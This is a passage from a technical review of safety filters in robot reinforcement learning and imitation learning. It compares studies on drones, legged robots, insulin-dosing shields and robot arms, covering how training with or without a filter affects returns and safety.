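The guarantee covers the policy and filter together, so the same filter must remain in use. In the earlier wall example, the filter cuts any speed above 0.2 to 0.2 when the robot is at x = 0.9. Proposals of 0.2, 1 and 5 then have the same effect and earn the same reward, so training gives the policy no reason to prefer 0.2. If engineers remove the filter, a policy that has learned to propose 5 drives into the wall. *CBF-RL* (Yang, Werner and colleagues, 2025) reports this dependence on the filter in navigation policies trained with a filter alone, and much less of it when training also penalised unsafe proposals.

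*Safe Reinforcement Learning using Action Projection* (Markgraf, Sawant and colleagues, 2025) calls this many-to-one mapping action aliasing. The theorem guarantees the best safe return only in the limit of unlimited training, as ε shrinks to zero, and aliasing can slow progress towards that limit. Many algorithms improve a policy by estimating how a small change in its action would affect the return. If the filter maps both the old action and the new one to the same safe action, the return doesn't change, and the algorithm can't tell which way to adjust the action.

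Markgraf and colleagues compare training with the filter as part of the environment, as in the theorem, to training with it as the last layer of the policy. They prove that the best achievable returns are the same under mild assumptions, but in their experiments aliasing did more damage when the filter was part of the policy. When the filter is part of the environment, a common remedy is to add a penalty proportional to the size of each correction. With a perfect filter, this need not reduce the best return, because the policy can propose the action the filter would have chosen and earn the same reward without the penalty.

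The filter must also stay the same after training. If engineers later block a cell on the long route through the building, the trained policy gets stuck there, just as the policy trained without the filter got stuck at the door, even if another route is open.

The policy must also observe whatever determines the filter's response. Mohnot and colleagues imagine placing a ball slightly to the left or right of the robot's hand. If the policy can't observe the ball, its inputs are identical in the two cases until the first correction, so it has no basis for choosing which way to move. Their method, CoFiT, fine-tunes an existing policy with the filter on. It gives the policy inputs showing how close the most pressing constraint is, how fast the robot is approaching it, which changes of action would lead away from it and what corrections the filter has made. It also penalises proposals that conflict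 with the filter. Compared with training through the filter alone, CoFiT reduced the time spent in violation by 91 per cent for one base policy and 21 per cent for another. On a real robot, the policy trained with CoFiT completed all ten reaching trials, whereas an operator had to stop five of the ten baseline trials.

The hardest condition to meet is that the filter be perfect. A filter that is too strict limits what training can achieve. If it forced the robot in the corridor example to take a 14-step detour, a policy trained with it could earn at most 0.488. A filter that is too lax is more dangerous, because training rewards the policy for finding the gap. If the filter failed to recognise the doorway when the robot approached at an angle, a policy could learn to approach at that angle.

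Computing the maximal safe set exactly is impractical for most robots. Oh and colleagues report that the standard numerical method works only up to about six continuous state dimensions, while their simulated car had 40 or 72 observations, depending on the task. They used two learned filters instead. The first simulated up to 100 steps of a fallback policy to check that the car could still stop safely, and it allowed no violations in five training runs on each of two tasks. The second used a network's estimate of whether a state was safe, and it allowed some violations, though fewer than either unfiltered baseline. With both filters, the final return matched or exceeded the baselines'.

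### Learned filters in FAITH and S2C

Zhang and colleagues' system, FAITH, learns its filter without a model of the robot. One network estimates the worst harm that will follow an action if the robot acts as safely as possible afterwards. A backup policy learns to choose actions with low predicted harm, which helps to train that estimate. A third network, the filter, adds a correction to the task policy's proposed action. Its training penalises large corrections and predicted harm, with increasing weight on harm. The task policy trains through this filter on the task reward alone. Zhang and colleagues apply the theorem to the ideal version of this design but state that it does not guarantee the safety of the learned version.

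They also tested what happens when the task policy does not train through the filter. In a simulated task where a car earns reward for driving in a circle inside walls, the average return fell from 19.20 to 8.96 and the share of safe episodes fell from 100 to 98.44 per cent. In a simpler task of controlling a point's position by accelerating and braking, safety fell from 100 to 97.52 per cent. Each result comes from only three training runs, and the return of 8.96 has a standard deviation of 5.21. The comparison also does not isolate the effect of training the policy through the filter, because the filter learned from different data in the two cases. Zhang and colleagues suggest that unsafe proposals from the policy that had not trained through the filter made it harder to learn a good filter. When they trained a new policy through a finished FAITH filter, it earned a return of 18.46 with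 no violations.

A deployment-only filter did much better on a simulated humanoid walking near protected areas. At one setting, a control barrier function added to a trained walking policy was safe in 99.71 per cent of episodes, with an average return of 2,362. FAITH achieved 99.95 per cent and 2,365, while the walking policy with no filter had an average return of 2,428. The control barrier function changed the commanded speed and direction, and left the policy to move the joints. The policy had been trained to follow such commands, so the corrected commands probably resembled those used in training.

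A second test pushed the robot at the start of each episode, sometimes so hard that it may have had no safe action left. The theorem doesn't cover such cases because they begin outside the maximal safe set. FAITH was safe in 85.45 per cent of episodes, slightly more than the safest barrier-function setting at 84.52 per cent. Its return was lower, at 80.0 compared with 115.5, because the robot gave up its balance to stay clear of the protected area.

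*Turning Safety into Competence* (Wu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) extends the theorem to two-player games. It proves that if both players train to an equilibrium with perfect filters, neither can gain by switching to another safe strategy. The proof does not cover opponents who are willing to act unsafely. The paper's method, S2C, first trains a filter against a simulated adversary that tries to make the robot fail, then trains the task policy with that filter on and keeps the filter on during deployment.

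S2C was tested in a game between two four-legged robots on a field 5.2 metres long and 3 metres wide. A robot loses at once if it falls, leaves the field or causes a collision. The rival policies used four other methods of learning safety, with the same learning algorithm, network design and training schedule. Each rival played both without a filter and with S2C's filter added at deployment. In the version where one robot attacks and the other defends, the average results over five training runs were as follows:

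| Training method | Wins without filter (%) | Wins with filter (%) | Safe games without filter (%) | Safe games with filter (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Episode ends at a violation | 68.1 | 46.0 | 69.7 | 69.1 |
| Fixed penalty for violations | 51.4 | 41.6 | 68.9 | 76.6 |
| Limit on expected violations | 22.3 | 30.6 | 46.9 | 71.4 |
| Adjustable penalty weight | 63.0 | 49.5 | 67.6 | 75.7 |
| S2C, filter on in training | – | 77.5 | – | 87.9 |

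Adding the filter lowered the win rate of three of the four rivals. For the policies whose training episodes ended at a violation, the win rate fell by 22 percentage points and play became no safer. Wu and colleagues attribute the poor results to policies repeatedly proposing unsafe actions, which triggered frequent interventions. All the policies in the filtered column used the same filter, so a bad filter alone can't explain why S2C won so much more often.

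The loss was smaller in a symmetric version of the game, where both robots try to reach the opposite end first. The filter made all four rivals safer, by 3.4 to 22.4 percentage points, and changed their win rates by −4.7 to +7.4 points. S2C won 76.5 per cent of its games in this version, while the best filtered rival won 53.5 per cent. Even with its filter, S2C broke a safety rule in about one game in ten, and Wu and colleagues leave open what can be guaranteed when filters are imperfect.

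### Training with a filter in order to remove it

Some filters are available only during training, for example because they need more computing power than the robot can carry. *Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Advantage-Based Intervention* (Wagener, Boots and Cheng, 2021) presents SAILR, a method designed for this case that uses interventions to teach the policy to act safely without them.

SAILR's filter compares the estimated risk of the proposed action with that of a backup policy's action. If the difference exceeds a threshold, the backup policy takes over and steers the system to safety. In the training data, however, the episode ends with a reward of −1 when the backup policy takes over. The trained policy therefore learns to avoid interventions, whereas a policy trained in the filtered process may learn to rely on them.

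If rewards lie between 0 and 1, the learned policy's return falls short of that of any comparison policy by at most

2P/(1 − γ) + ε,

where P is the probability that the comparison policy would trigger an intervention, with later steps counting less, and ε is the learned policy's shortfall in the modified training task. With γ = 0.95, the highest possible return is 20. The first term is 0.4 if P is 0.01, but 20 if P is 0.5, at which point the bound guarantees nothing. SAILR can therefore perform poorly if the best strategy often enters situations where the filter would intervene. With a threshold of zero and accurate risk estimates, the learned policy's probability of failure without the filter is at most that of the backup policy plus ε.

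The safety result requires that whenever the filter would block one action, it would allow another. Wagener and colleagues call such a set of blocked actions partial. Without this property, even an optimal policy may enter a state where every action triggers an intervention, because the reward it collects on the way can outweigh the penalty.

A policy trained with a safety filter can be unsafe without it. In an experiment by Wagener and colleagues, a simulated robot earned reward for running fast and had to keep one part of its body within a range of heights. A simple filter that predicted the height after the next action prevented every violation in training, but the resulting policy was consistently unsafe when the filter was removed. The researchers think the likely reason is that the filter blocked every available action in some states. Policies trained with a filter that planned several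 steps ahead remained safe without it.

SAILR also doesn't teach the policy what to do after an intervention, because each training episode ends at the first one. If engineers keep the filter on at deployment as an extra precaution, a single intervention can put the policy in a state it has never practised recovering from.

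## Experiments with filtered reinforcement learning

To measure how much harm comes from running a policy with a filter it wasn't trained with, researchers need to train one policy with the filter and another without it, then test each with the filter on and off. Few studies include all four combinations. Krasowski and colleagues surveyed 21 general methods that give reinforcement learning hard safety guarantees, and only one added the filter solely at deployment. Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues report all four results for a small quadrotor drone.

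### A simulated drone with and without its filter

The drone, a simulated Crazyflie 2.0, had five seconds to fly a figure-eight in three dimensions. The policy set the thrust of each rotor 50 times a second, so a flight had 250 steps. The reward at each step was exp(−2d²), where d is the distance in metres between the drone and its target position. The maximum total reward was 250. The reward for a step is 0.98 when the drone is 10 centimetres from the target and 0.14 when it is one metre away.

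The constraints limited the drone's position, speed, tilt and rate of rotation. The position limits were 5 per cent tighter than the path, so a drone that followed the path exactly would break them. The predictive filter simulated 20 steps, or 0.4 seconds, ahead.

Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues trained each kind of policy five times with different random seeds and tested it from 100 starting states that the filter had certified as safe. The average returns were as follows:

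| | Filter off in use | Filter on in use |
|---|---|---|
| No filter in training | 222.1 | 200.2 |
| Filter in training | 31.2 | 214.1 |

Adding the filter to a policy trained without it lowered performance by 21.9 points. Training with the filter recovered 13.9 of those points, leaving performance 8.0 points below that of the unfiltered policy.

Part of the remaining gap comes from the constraints themselves, because the unfiltered policy scored 222.1 while breaking them. The position limits alone should lower the score by only a few points, since they keep the drone at most about 10 centimetres from the path. The limits on speed and tilt may lower it more. The gap may also exist because the filter is too cautious, or because the policy has not reached the optimum that the theorem in the previous section describes.

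On these averages, better preparation could avoid nearly two thirds of the loss. However, the standard deviations are large (17.1 for the score of 200.2 and 14.0 for the score of 214.1), and they combine differences between starting states with differences between training runs. If nearly all the variation comes from the starting states, the 13.9-point gap is reliable, because every policy faced the same 100 starting states. If it comes from the training runs, the gap is only about 1.4 standard errors, with five runs on each side, and could be due to chance.

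The fall to 31.2 is far too large for that doubt to matter. With the filter off, every kind of policy broke the limits, but the one trained with the filter could no longer follow the path either. Its standard deviation was 44.8, more than its average, so a minority of flights must have gone much better than the rest.

### Three changes to training

The policy that scored 214.1 differed from the baseline in three ways:

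- **Filtering actions.** The filter corrects unsafe actions during training. The learning algorithm stores the action the policy proposed, together with the result of the action the drone carried out.
- **Penalising corrections.** Training subtracts α times the squared size of each correction from the reward. In the four-way comparison, α was 1.
- **Safe resets.** Before each training episode, the filter checks the randomly chosen starting state. If it can't find a safe sequence of actions from there, the program draws another state.

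Each change can work without the others. For instance, the filter can calculate a correction and reduce the reward accordingly while the drone still carries out the original command. Pizarro Bejarano, Brunke and Schoellig, in *Improving Safety Filter Integration for Enhanced Reinforcement Learning in Robotics*, give results for all eight combinations, each tested with the filter on:

| Filtering actions | Penalising corrections | Safe resets | Return | Training steps in violation (%) |
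|---|---|---|---|---|
| No | No | No | 200.2 | 82.8 |
| No | Yes | No | 210.0 | 71.6 |
| No | No | Yes | 213.3 | 73.3 |
| No | Yes | Yes | 210.9 | 67.4 |
| Yes | No | No | 206.1 | 8.3 |
| Yes | Yes | No | 208.6 | 8.4 |
| Yes | No | Yes | 211.3 | 0.23 |
| Yes | Yes | Yes | 214.1 | 0.22 |

Safe resets alone recovered 13.1 points, even though the filter never changed an action during that training. Filtering actions alone recovered 5.9 points. Averaged over all settings of the other two changes, safe resets added 6.2 points, penalising corrections added 3.2 and filtering actions added 1.4. Practice with the filter therefore can't account for all of the 13.9 points.

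Much of the benefit of safe resets may come from the states they let the policy train on. The tests always began in states from which the drone could stay within its limits, and safe resets made training begin in such states too. Without them, a policy spent part of its training in situations that the tests never included, where no command could have kept the drone safe.

Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues also tested a simpler method. They trained policies without a filter but subtracted a constant β from the reward at every step that broke a limit. With β = 0.1, the policy scored 210.3 once the filter was on, only 3.8 points less than the policy with all three changes.

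| Penalty β for each violation | Return, filter off | Return, filter on | Loss from adding the filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 222.1 | 200.2 | 21.9 |
| 0.01 | 229.0 | 208.3 | 20.7 |
| 0.1 | 222.2 | 210.3 | 11.9 |
| 1 | 206.8 | 199.1 | 7.7 |

The loss shrinks as the penalty grows, probably because the filter has less to correct when the policy proposes fewer unsafe actions. At β = 1, though, the policy does worse both with and without the filter. The loss of 21.9 points is for a policy trained with no information about the limits. Most engineers would provide some, so this baseline is close to the worst case for a deployment-only filter.

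Filtering actions had a much larger effect on safety during training. The share of training steps that broke a limit fell from 82.8 per cent to 0.22 per cent with all three changes. It didn't reach zero because the filter could exceed a limit slightly, with a penalty, when it found no fully safe solution. Policies with filtered actions and safe resets also needed 2.5 times fewer steps than the baseline to pass a return of 200. Each step took about five times as long to compute, so the method is most useful when steps are hard to collect, as they are on a physical drone.

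### Chattering and flights with a real drone

Return is a poor measure of chattering, so Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues also measure the rate of change of the inputs, which is higher when the flight is jerkier. They divide the difference between each pair of consecutive inputs by the time between them, square the results, add them up over the flight and take the square root.

In simulation, this measure fell from 16.4 for the baseline to 7.5 for the policy with all three changes. The policy with safe resets alone had the highest value, 23.4, although its return of 213.3 was almost the best. It followed the path well on average, but its commands fluctuated.

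The multi-step filter from the previous section reduces chattering without retraining. In separate flights on real Crazyflie drones, a ten-step version lowered the input rate by 80 per cent compared with a one-step filter. In one example, a multi-step filter cut the width of the oscillation from 16.3 to 3.6 centimetres. The tests in the tables above already used a two-step filter, so a standard one-step filter might have made the unprepared policy's flights rougher.

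For the main experiment on a real drone, the researchers trained policies in simulation with random variations in the drone's dynamics. Each policy then flew a flat figure-eight twice in 15 seconds, with the filter on. The highest possible return was 375, and each result is an average of five flights:

| Training | Return | Input rate of change |
|---|---|---|
| No filter, no penalty | 263.5 | 237.3 |
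| No filter, violation penalty β = 1 | 311.7 | 143.8 |
| All three changes, α = 0.1 | 314.2 | 234.8 |
| All three changes, α = 1 | 316.1 | 199.9 |
| All three changes, α = 10 | 305.5 | 154.0 |

On the real drone, the unprepared policy earned 17 per cent less reward than the best prepared one, a larger difference than in simulation. Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues suggest that the filter was more cautious there and so caused a larger distribution shift. A predictive filter widens its safety margins when its model is less accurate, and the mismatch between predicted and actual motion was several times larger than in simulation.

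But the violation penalty alone recovered 48.2 of the 52.6 points between the worst and best policies, and it gave the smoothest flights. For this task, learning about the limits mattered much more than training with the filter. The published returns for the real drone cover only flights with the filter on, so they don't show how much the filter itself reduced returns.

### Replacement, projection and masking

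The drone filter uses projection. Krasowski and colleagues had earlier compared projection with replacement and masking on two simulated tasks, balancing a pendulum and holding a quadrotor steady in a vertical plane. They used five learning algorithms with ten seeds each. Every filtered policy trained with its filter, so the results don't measure how much adding a filter after training hurts performance. But all the filters used the same set of safe states, so any differences between them come from how they changed the actions.

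On the quadrotor task, replacing an unsafe action with a random safe one gave the highest average return. Replacement also intervened less often than projection, which is surprising because projection stays as close as possible to the action the policy proposed. Krasowski and colleagues attribute this to projection usually picking an action on the edge of the safe set. The next state then tends to have few safe actions, and after several unsafe proposals in a row there may be hardly any left. Small numerical errors sometimes left the projection with no solution, so the program had to reuse an earlier solution or switch to a failsafe controller.

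A small correction can lead to more corrections later. Krasowski and colleagues propose that future filters project to a point inside the safe set, at a learned distance from its boundary.

Masking worked well on the pendulum but gave mixed results on the quadrotor. Masking is simple when a policy chooses from a short list of actions. With continuous actions, the program must describe the set of safe actions at every step, and the available method did this efficiently only when that set was roughly box-shaped.

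The benchmark results also support penalising corrections. Subtracting a constant from the reward at every intervention gave the highest returns and the fewest interventions, for both replacement and projection. On average, these policies earned more than policies trained without a filter. In another variant, storing the safe action in the training data instead of the proposed one helped with projection but hurt with replacement, probably because a random replacement is often an action the policy would rarely choose.

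### Removing the filter after training

Noisy sensors and limited computing power can both be reasons to use a filter only in training. The drone's fall from 214.1 to 31.2 suggests this is dangerous. But Yang and colleagues claim that their method, CBF-RL, leads a policy to internalise the constraint, so it behaves safely after the filter is removed.

Their main test is a simulated robot that crosses a square area with randomly placed obstacles. The policy sets the robot's velocity directly, and a run succeeds if the robot reaches its goal without hitting anything. CBF-RL combines a control barrier function filter with a penalty that grows as a proposal breaks the barrier condition or differs from the filter's correction. Yang and colleagues also trained policies with only one of the two, or with neither, and tested them on 1,000 random layouts:

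| Training | Success with filter (%) | Success without filter (%) |
|---|---|---|
| No filter, no safety penalty | – | 51.4 |
| Safety penalty only | – | 91.9 |
| Filter only | 98.8 | 38.7 |
| Filter and safety penalty | 99.0 | 92.7 |

When tested without the filter, the policy that had trained with the filter alone did worse than a policy that had trained with no protection. During training, the filter had prevented collisions that could have taught the first policy to avoid obstacles, while the unprotected policy had experienced such collisions.

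Most of the internalising seems to come from the penalty. With the filter off, the policy trained with both the filter and the penalty scored only 0.8 percentage points more than the policy trained with the penalty alone, a difference that could easily be due to chance over 1,000 layouts. When the researchers added random disturbances to the robot's motion in training and testing, the gap grew to 4.1 points (91.7 against 87.6 per cent), so the filter may help more when movement is uncertain.

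"Internalise" is also a strong word for these results, because the full method's failure rate rose from 1.0 to 7.3 per cent without the filter. Yang and colleagues showed that the method transfers to a real humanoid robot, which walked around obstacles with no filter even when its velocity command pointed at them. The robot also climbed stairs 30 centimetres high, where it caught its feet on the steps under a policy trained without CBF-RL. These demonstrations don't give a failure rate. The study also didn't test a policy that was given the filter only at deployment, so it can't show how much worse such a policy would perform.

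In *SAFTER*, Cinun and Hu (2026) found a smaller drop with a simulated four-legged robot that used laser distance measurements to navigate between obstacles. Their filter checks whether the robot could still brake to a stop over the next four seconds without hitting anything. It checks 120 directions at 20 future moments, then merges all the conditions into a single constraint that it can solve with a formula.

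On the maps used in training, the SAFTER policy succeeded in 99.7 per cent of runs with the filter and 95.1 per cent without it. CBF-RL's success rate barely changed, from 84.8 per cent with the filter to 84.3 per cent without it. The success rate of a method whose filter considered only the current distance to obstacles, not the room left for braking, fell from 90.1 to 76.6 per cent.

The weight of the penalty explains much of the difference from the drone. The drone policy that collapsed had trained with α = 1. Its reward suffered little when it proposed an unsafe action, and the filter then dealt with the consequences. Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues also tried other weights:

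| Weight α on corrections | Return, filter on | Return, filter off |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 212.6 | 11.2 |
| 1 | 214.1 | 31.2 |
| 10 | 210.7 | 210.7 |
| 100 | 202.4 | 202.3 |

At α = 10, removing the filter left the average unchanged, but the standard deviation rose from 14.0 to 50.0, so some flights still went badly. At α = 100, the average hardly changed and the standard deviation rose only from 13.4 to 19.1. Without the filter, policies trained with heavier penalties committed fewer violations, but every policy still committed some. The weight that gave the best return with the filter was one of the two that left the policy unable to fly without it.

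The kind of command probably matters too. The drone policy controlled rotor thrust, and a wrong thrust can tip a drone over. The policies in the navigation studies only choose a velocity, and in SAFTER a separate walking controller keeps the robot upright. Stability theory suggests that an error is more likely to fade in such a system than in a drone that depends on its policy to stay level. The studies also measure performance differently, since a navigation run counts as a success if the robot arrives by any safe route, while the drone loses reward whenever it is off its path. None of the studies tests these explanations separately from the penalty.

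Cinun and Hu switched the filter off only on the training maps. On three unfamiliar maps, with the filter on, the success rate fell to 98.8, 88.6 and 61.4 per cent as the gaps between obstacles narrowed and the shapes became less familiar. Training with a filter therefore doesn't prepare a policy for every situation in which it will later run with that filter.

Success also depended heavily on how the policy learned from the filter's corrections. SAFTER's training calculates exactly how a small change in the proposed action would change the filtered one. A variant's training assumed that the two actions always change by the same amount, which is wrong whenever the filter intervenes. The filter worked identically in both versions, but success on the hardest map fell from 61.4 per cent with SAFTER to 6.2 per cent with the variant. The drop resulted from action aliasing, as the variant kept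 adjusting proposed actions in directions that the filter cancelled out.

Cinun and Hu also removed the penalty on corrections from the reward. The success rate fell slightly on the easiest of the unfamiliar maps, from 98.8 to 95.6 per cent, but rose from 61.4 to 76.2 per cent on the hardest. A penalty on corrections can therefore prepare a policy to work without its filter but make the policy and filter together less successful in unfamiliar surroundings.

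### A filter for unfamiliar patients

In the experiments so far, the filter was the main source of change between training and use. *Safety Generalization Under Distribution Shift in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Kwon, Lamp and Feng, 2026) studies a case where the outside world changes and a deployment-only filter helps. Every five minutes, its policies recommend insulin doses and meals to simulated people with diabetes. The aim is to keep blood glucose between 70 and 180 milligrams per decilitre (mg/dL), because low values are acutely dangerous and high values are also harmful.

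The researchers tested eight algorithms that build constraints into training. They trained each policy on one simulated patient, then tested it on nine others who absorbed and responded to insulin differently. Seven of the algorithms kept glucose in range for 83 to 89 per cent of the time on the training patient, but only 74 to 78 per cent on the new patients. The eighth, PCPO, had already failed in training, with 37 per cent. The constraints learned in training therefore failed to transfer to new patients, even though no filter was involved.

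Kwon and colleagues then added a predictive shield without retraining the policies. The shield takes the policy's most probable insulin doses, combines each with every possible meal size, and forecasts the patient's glucose for each combination. If a forecast is too low or too high, the shield makes that combination less probable, by a factor of about 150 at the mildest setting. The threshold for too low is 80 mg/dL, a margin of 10 above the real limit. If glucose has already fallen below 60, the shield favours a meal and discourages insulin regardless of the forecast.

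The largest gains were for patients with type 2 diabetes who used an insulin pump. Their time in range rose by 14.2 percentage points to 93.0 per cent with PPO-Lag, an algorithm that adjusts its penalty weight during training, and by 13.5 points to 95.1 per cent with the algorithm CPO. The shield raised time in range in 22 of the 24 combinations of algorithm and type of diabetes, and lowered it by about 0.2 points or less in the other two. Glucose became more variable in five combinations. Kwon and colleagues attribute this to emergency meals, which raise glucose suddenly.

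The shield had information that the policy lacked, because it adapted its forecasts to each patient's recent glucose, insulin and meals, while the policy's rule stayed fixed after training on one person. A policy that kept its training patient in range most of the time had also encountered many normal glucose levels, so a correction that brought a new patient back to normal returned the policy to states familiar from training. Because the shield reweighted the policy's own options, it usually selected a dose that the policy had already rated as reasonable.

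A second filter, based on fixed rules, often made things worse. It forced a meal and blocked insulin when glucose was below 70, blocked insulin when glucose was below 100 and falling, and forced an insulin dose when glucose was above 250 and little earlier insulin was still active. These were the results on new patients with type 1 diabetes, whose bodies make no insulin, for policies trained with PPO-Lag:

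| Filter | Time in range (%) | Low-glucose events (%) | High-glucose events (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 78.7 | 13.3 | 2.0 |
| Fixed rules | 73.2 | 3.5 | 14.2 |
| Predictive shield | 85.8 | 4.0 | 2.4 |

The rules prevented most of the low glucose values but caused many more high ones. Kwon and colleagues describe a feedback loop in which a forced insulin dose lowers glucose too far, the filter then forces a meal, and glucose climbs again. This is compounding error, but much of it comes from the filter, because insulin takes hours to act and rules based only on the current state can't account for that delay. The swings may also have taken the policy into unfamiliar states. The study doesn't include a policy trained with the fixed rules, which would be needed to separate the two causes.

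The predictive shield did better than the fixed rules because its corrections took later effects into account, not because it intervened less often. With PPO-Lag, it intervened in 28 per cent of decisions, compared with 21 per cent for the fixed rules.

Even so, when glucose was between 60 and 80 mg/dL, small forecast errors made the predictive shield recommend one emergency meal after another. Kwon and colleagues therefore switched off the forecasts in that range and left the decision to the policy.

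The shield did little to improve a poor policy. With PCPO, time in range for type 1 patients was about 35 per cent with or without the shield, because it mainly chooses among doses that the policy is already likely to choose. For patients with type 2 diabetes and no pump, the fixed rules raised PCPO's time in range from 43.0 to 47.3 per cent, while the predictive shield raised it to 45.4 per cent. A filter that overrides the policy can be the better choice when the policy is poor.

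Most of the gains remained when patients ignored some of the advice. For PPO-Lag, the gain averaged across diabetes types was 5.6 points when patients followed every recommendation and 5.0 when they followed half.

The safety guarantee is weaker than these results might suggest. Kwon and colleagues prove that an action the shield permits is no more likely to lead to a glucose value below 70 mg/dL than the forecast is to overestimate glucose by more than 10 mg/dL. But in one test of the forecasting model, the average error ranged from 8 mg/dL for adults with type 2 diabetes to 30 mg/dL for children with type 1, so a margin of 10 offers those children little assurance. The simulations also leave out events such as unannounced meals and acute stress, which could make the forecasts wrong when the patient most needs them.

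## Experiments with robots trained on demonstrations

A policy that learns from demonstrations usually can't train with its safety filter, as one that learns by trial and error can, because people record the demonstrations without a filter. Researchers have tried designing filters whose corrections stay close to what the demonstrators did. They have also tried recording more varied demonstrations, so that a correction is less likely to put the robot in a situation the demonstrations don't cover.

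### Braking along the planned path

Römer and colleagues redesigned the safety filter for robots that run diffusion policies, which start from random noise and refine it step by step into a chunk of actions. Many filters for such robots steer the arm off its path when a person approaches. The redesigned filter, path-consistent safety filtering (PACS), keeps the arm on its path and changes only its speed.

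PACS converts the policy's chunk of actions into a series of arm positions and computes the fastest smooth movement through all of them. It then checks, a thousand times a second, a short piece of this movement followed by a stop on the same path. It computes everywhere the arm could be during that time, allowing for tracking errors, and everywhere the person could be, allowing for sensor delay and a maximum speed. The arm continues if the two regions don't overlap, and otherwise carries out the last stopping movement that passed the check. A second mode permits contact as long as the arm's kinetic energy stays below an injury threshold, which is 0.265 joules for a hand that is free to move and 0.001 joules for a fork near an eye.

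Braking can still create an unfamiliar state if the policy observes velocity, as in the earlier wall example, where the position was familiar but not in combination with a low speed. Römer and colleagues therefore give the policy joint angles and camera images but no velocities, so a slowed arm produces much the same observation as an arm at that point in a demonstration. The match isn't exact, because the person keeps moving while the arm waits. In the simulated tests, the policy also received positions from the last two time steps, from which it could in principle infer speed. Braking did no measurable harm in these tests, but the study does not compare this policy with one that observes velocity directly, so it is unclear how much omitting velocity matters.

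The simulated tests used three standard tasks: lifting an object, moving a can and fitting a square nut onto a peg. The policy learned each task from 200 demonstrations. During the tests, a ball moved around the table and the arm had to avoid it. Success rates over 100 trials per task were as follows:

| Controller | Lift (%) | Can (%) | Square (%) | Average (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct control, no filter | 100 | 99 | 74 | 91 |
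| PACS with braking switched off | 92 | 83 | 34 | 70 |
| Barrier-function filter | 11 | 0 | 0 | 4 |
| PACS, stopping before contact | 97 | 80 | 30 | 69 |
| PACS, allowing gentle contact | 93 | 85 | 38 | 72 |

The fair baseline for PACS is 70 per cent rather than 91 per cent, because Römer and colleagues attribute most of the gap between the two to small errors in converting gripper positions into joint angles, which happen whether or not the arm brakes. Differences of two or three points could be due to chance with this number of trials, so braking did not detectably lower the success rate. With the barrier-function filter, which steers the arm away from the ball, almost no trials succeeded.

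A version of PACS that stayed on the path but planned a separate movement for each action, rather than one for the whole chunk, succeeded in only 41 to 44 per cent of trials. Earlier path-consistent filters accept one target position at a time and assume that the arm stops there. When a policy outputs many closely spaced targets, the arm must either stop at each one or skip some.

Römer and colleagues tested a real robot arm on a sorting task in which it put red blocks into a box while a person picked up green ones. The robot succeeded in 13 of 30 trials (43 per cent) with the barrier-function filter and 24 of 30 (80 per cent) with PACS, a difference too large to attribute to chance. Without a filter, it succeeded in 77 per cent of trials, but every trial included a safety violation.

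The researchers also plotted the gripper's path over the region that the demonstrations covered. The gripper slowed near the person's hand and stayed inside the region with PACS, but often left it with the barrier function. The policy then had difficulty returning, and usually took a few seconds when it did. These plots are more direct evidence of covariate shift than a success rate, because they show where the robot went. However, they cover only a random selection of trials and only the gripper's position. Comparing how often trials failed after leaving the region with how often they failed when the gripper stayed inside would provide stronger evidence.

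PACS suits obstacles that move. The arm waits for a person to take their hand away and then continues, but if a box stays on the path, the arm waits indefinitely. Römer and colleagues leave fixed obstacles to future work.

### More varied demonstrations

*Intervention-Robust VLA* (Huang, Chang and colleagues, 2026) deals with fixed obstacles by changing the demonstrations. In each trial, a robot arm had to put a sponge into a basket or close a drawer, with an obstacle on the direct route. The researchers tested two vision-language-action models, π0.5 and GR00T N1.5. Their filter locates the obstacle with a camera and depth sensor, encloses it and the gripper in ellipsoids, and makes the smallest change to each command that keeps the ellipsoids apart.

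Each policy learned from 50 shared demonstrations and 150 more of one of these kinds:

- **Direct routes.** There were obstacles in the scene but not in the way, and the operator moved straight to the goal.
- **Varied routes.** There were no obstacles, and the operator took curved paths or paths shifted to the left or right.
- **Avoidance routes.** An obstacle blocked the direct route, and the operator went over it or around either side.

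The data budget was therefore the same for every policy. Success rates over 20 trials per condition were as follows:

| Task and model | Direct routes, no filter (%) | Direct routes, filter (%) | Varied routes, filter (%) | Avoidance routes, filter (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sponge, π0.5 | 30 | 5 | 65 | 75 |
| Sponge, GR00T N1.5 | 35 | 40 | 75 | 75 |
| Drawer, π0.5 | 45 | 5 | 75 | 90 |
| Drawer, GR00T N1.5 | 70 | 40 | 70 | 90 |

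The filter prevented every collision. Without it, policies trained on direct routes collided in every trial, including the ones they completed.

Adding the filter cut π0.5's successes on the sponge task from six to one. The researchers also scored partial progress through four milestones: approaching the sponge, grasping it, moving it to the basket and placing it inside. The average score fell from 0.38 to 0.13. If the milestones count equally, most of the filtered trials ended before the robot approached the sponge.

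GR00T N1.5 is an exception on this task, since its success rate rose from 35 to 40 per cent with the filter. That is only one more success in 20 trials, so it is safest to assume that the filter made no difference. GR00T N1.5's success rate also fell less than π0.5's on the drawer task. It may generalise better to the positions that the filter produces, but the study doesn't test why the two models differ.

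The gains from varied demonstrations can't be due to more data, because the number of demonstrations was fixed. When Huang and colleagues cut the additional sponge demonstrations from 150 to 50, π0.5 still succeeded in 50 per cent of trials when those demonstrations used varied routes and 60 per cent when they used avoidance routes. In another test with a constant number of demonstrations, success rose as the operators used more routes around the obstacle. Some of the benefit also transferred between tasks. Training π0.5 on 100 avoidance demonstrations of the sponge task and 100 direct demonstrations of the drawer task gave 65 per cent success on the drawer task, compared with 5 per cent for direct demonstrations alone.

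The varied demonstrations did not make the filter unnecessary. The researchers ran the retrained π0.5 policies on the sponge task with the filter off and recorded the share of trials without a collision:

| Obstacles | Varied routes (%) | Avoidance routes (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Like those in data collection | 80 | 65 |
| Unfamiliar | 50 | 35 |

With the filter on, all four figures were 100 per cent.

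Surprisingly, the policy trained without obstacles had the fewest collisions. The difference is only three trials in each row, so it may be chance. But many of this policy's curved or shifted paths may also have missed the obstacle. If the policy's own path is clear in 16 of 20 trials, the filter has little to correct. Some of the rise from 5 to 65 per cent may then come from needing fewer interventions, not from recovering better after them. The study measured collisions, progress and success but not the number of interventions, so its results can't separate these two explanations.

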